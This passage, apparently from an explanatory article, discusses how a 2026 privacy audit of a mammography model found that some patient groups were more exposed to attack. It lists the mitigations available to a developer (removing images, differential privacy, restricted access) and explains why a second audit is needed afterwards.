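Groupings other than diagnosis are also worth checking, because the mammograms most at risk in the 2026 audit included many with suspicious findings that the model had no label for. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the same disparities extend to other kinds of attack. If a developer's own audit finds exposed patients, the developer can remove their images, train with differential privacy, or restrict access to the model. After removing images, the developer needs to run a second audit, because the remaining patients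 may have fewer similar patients in the training data.
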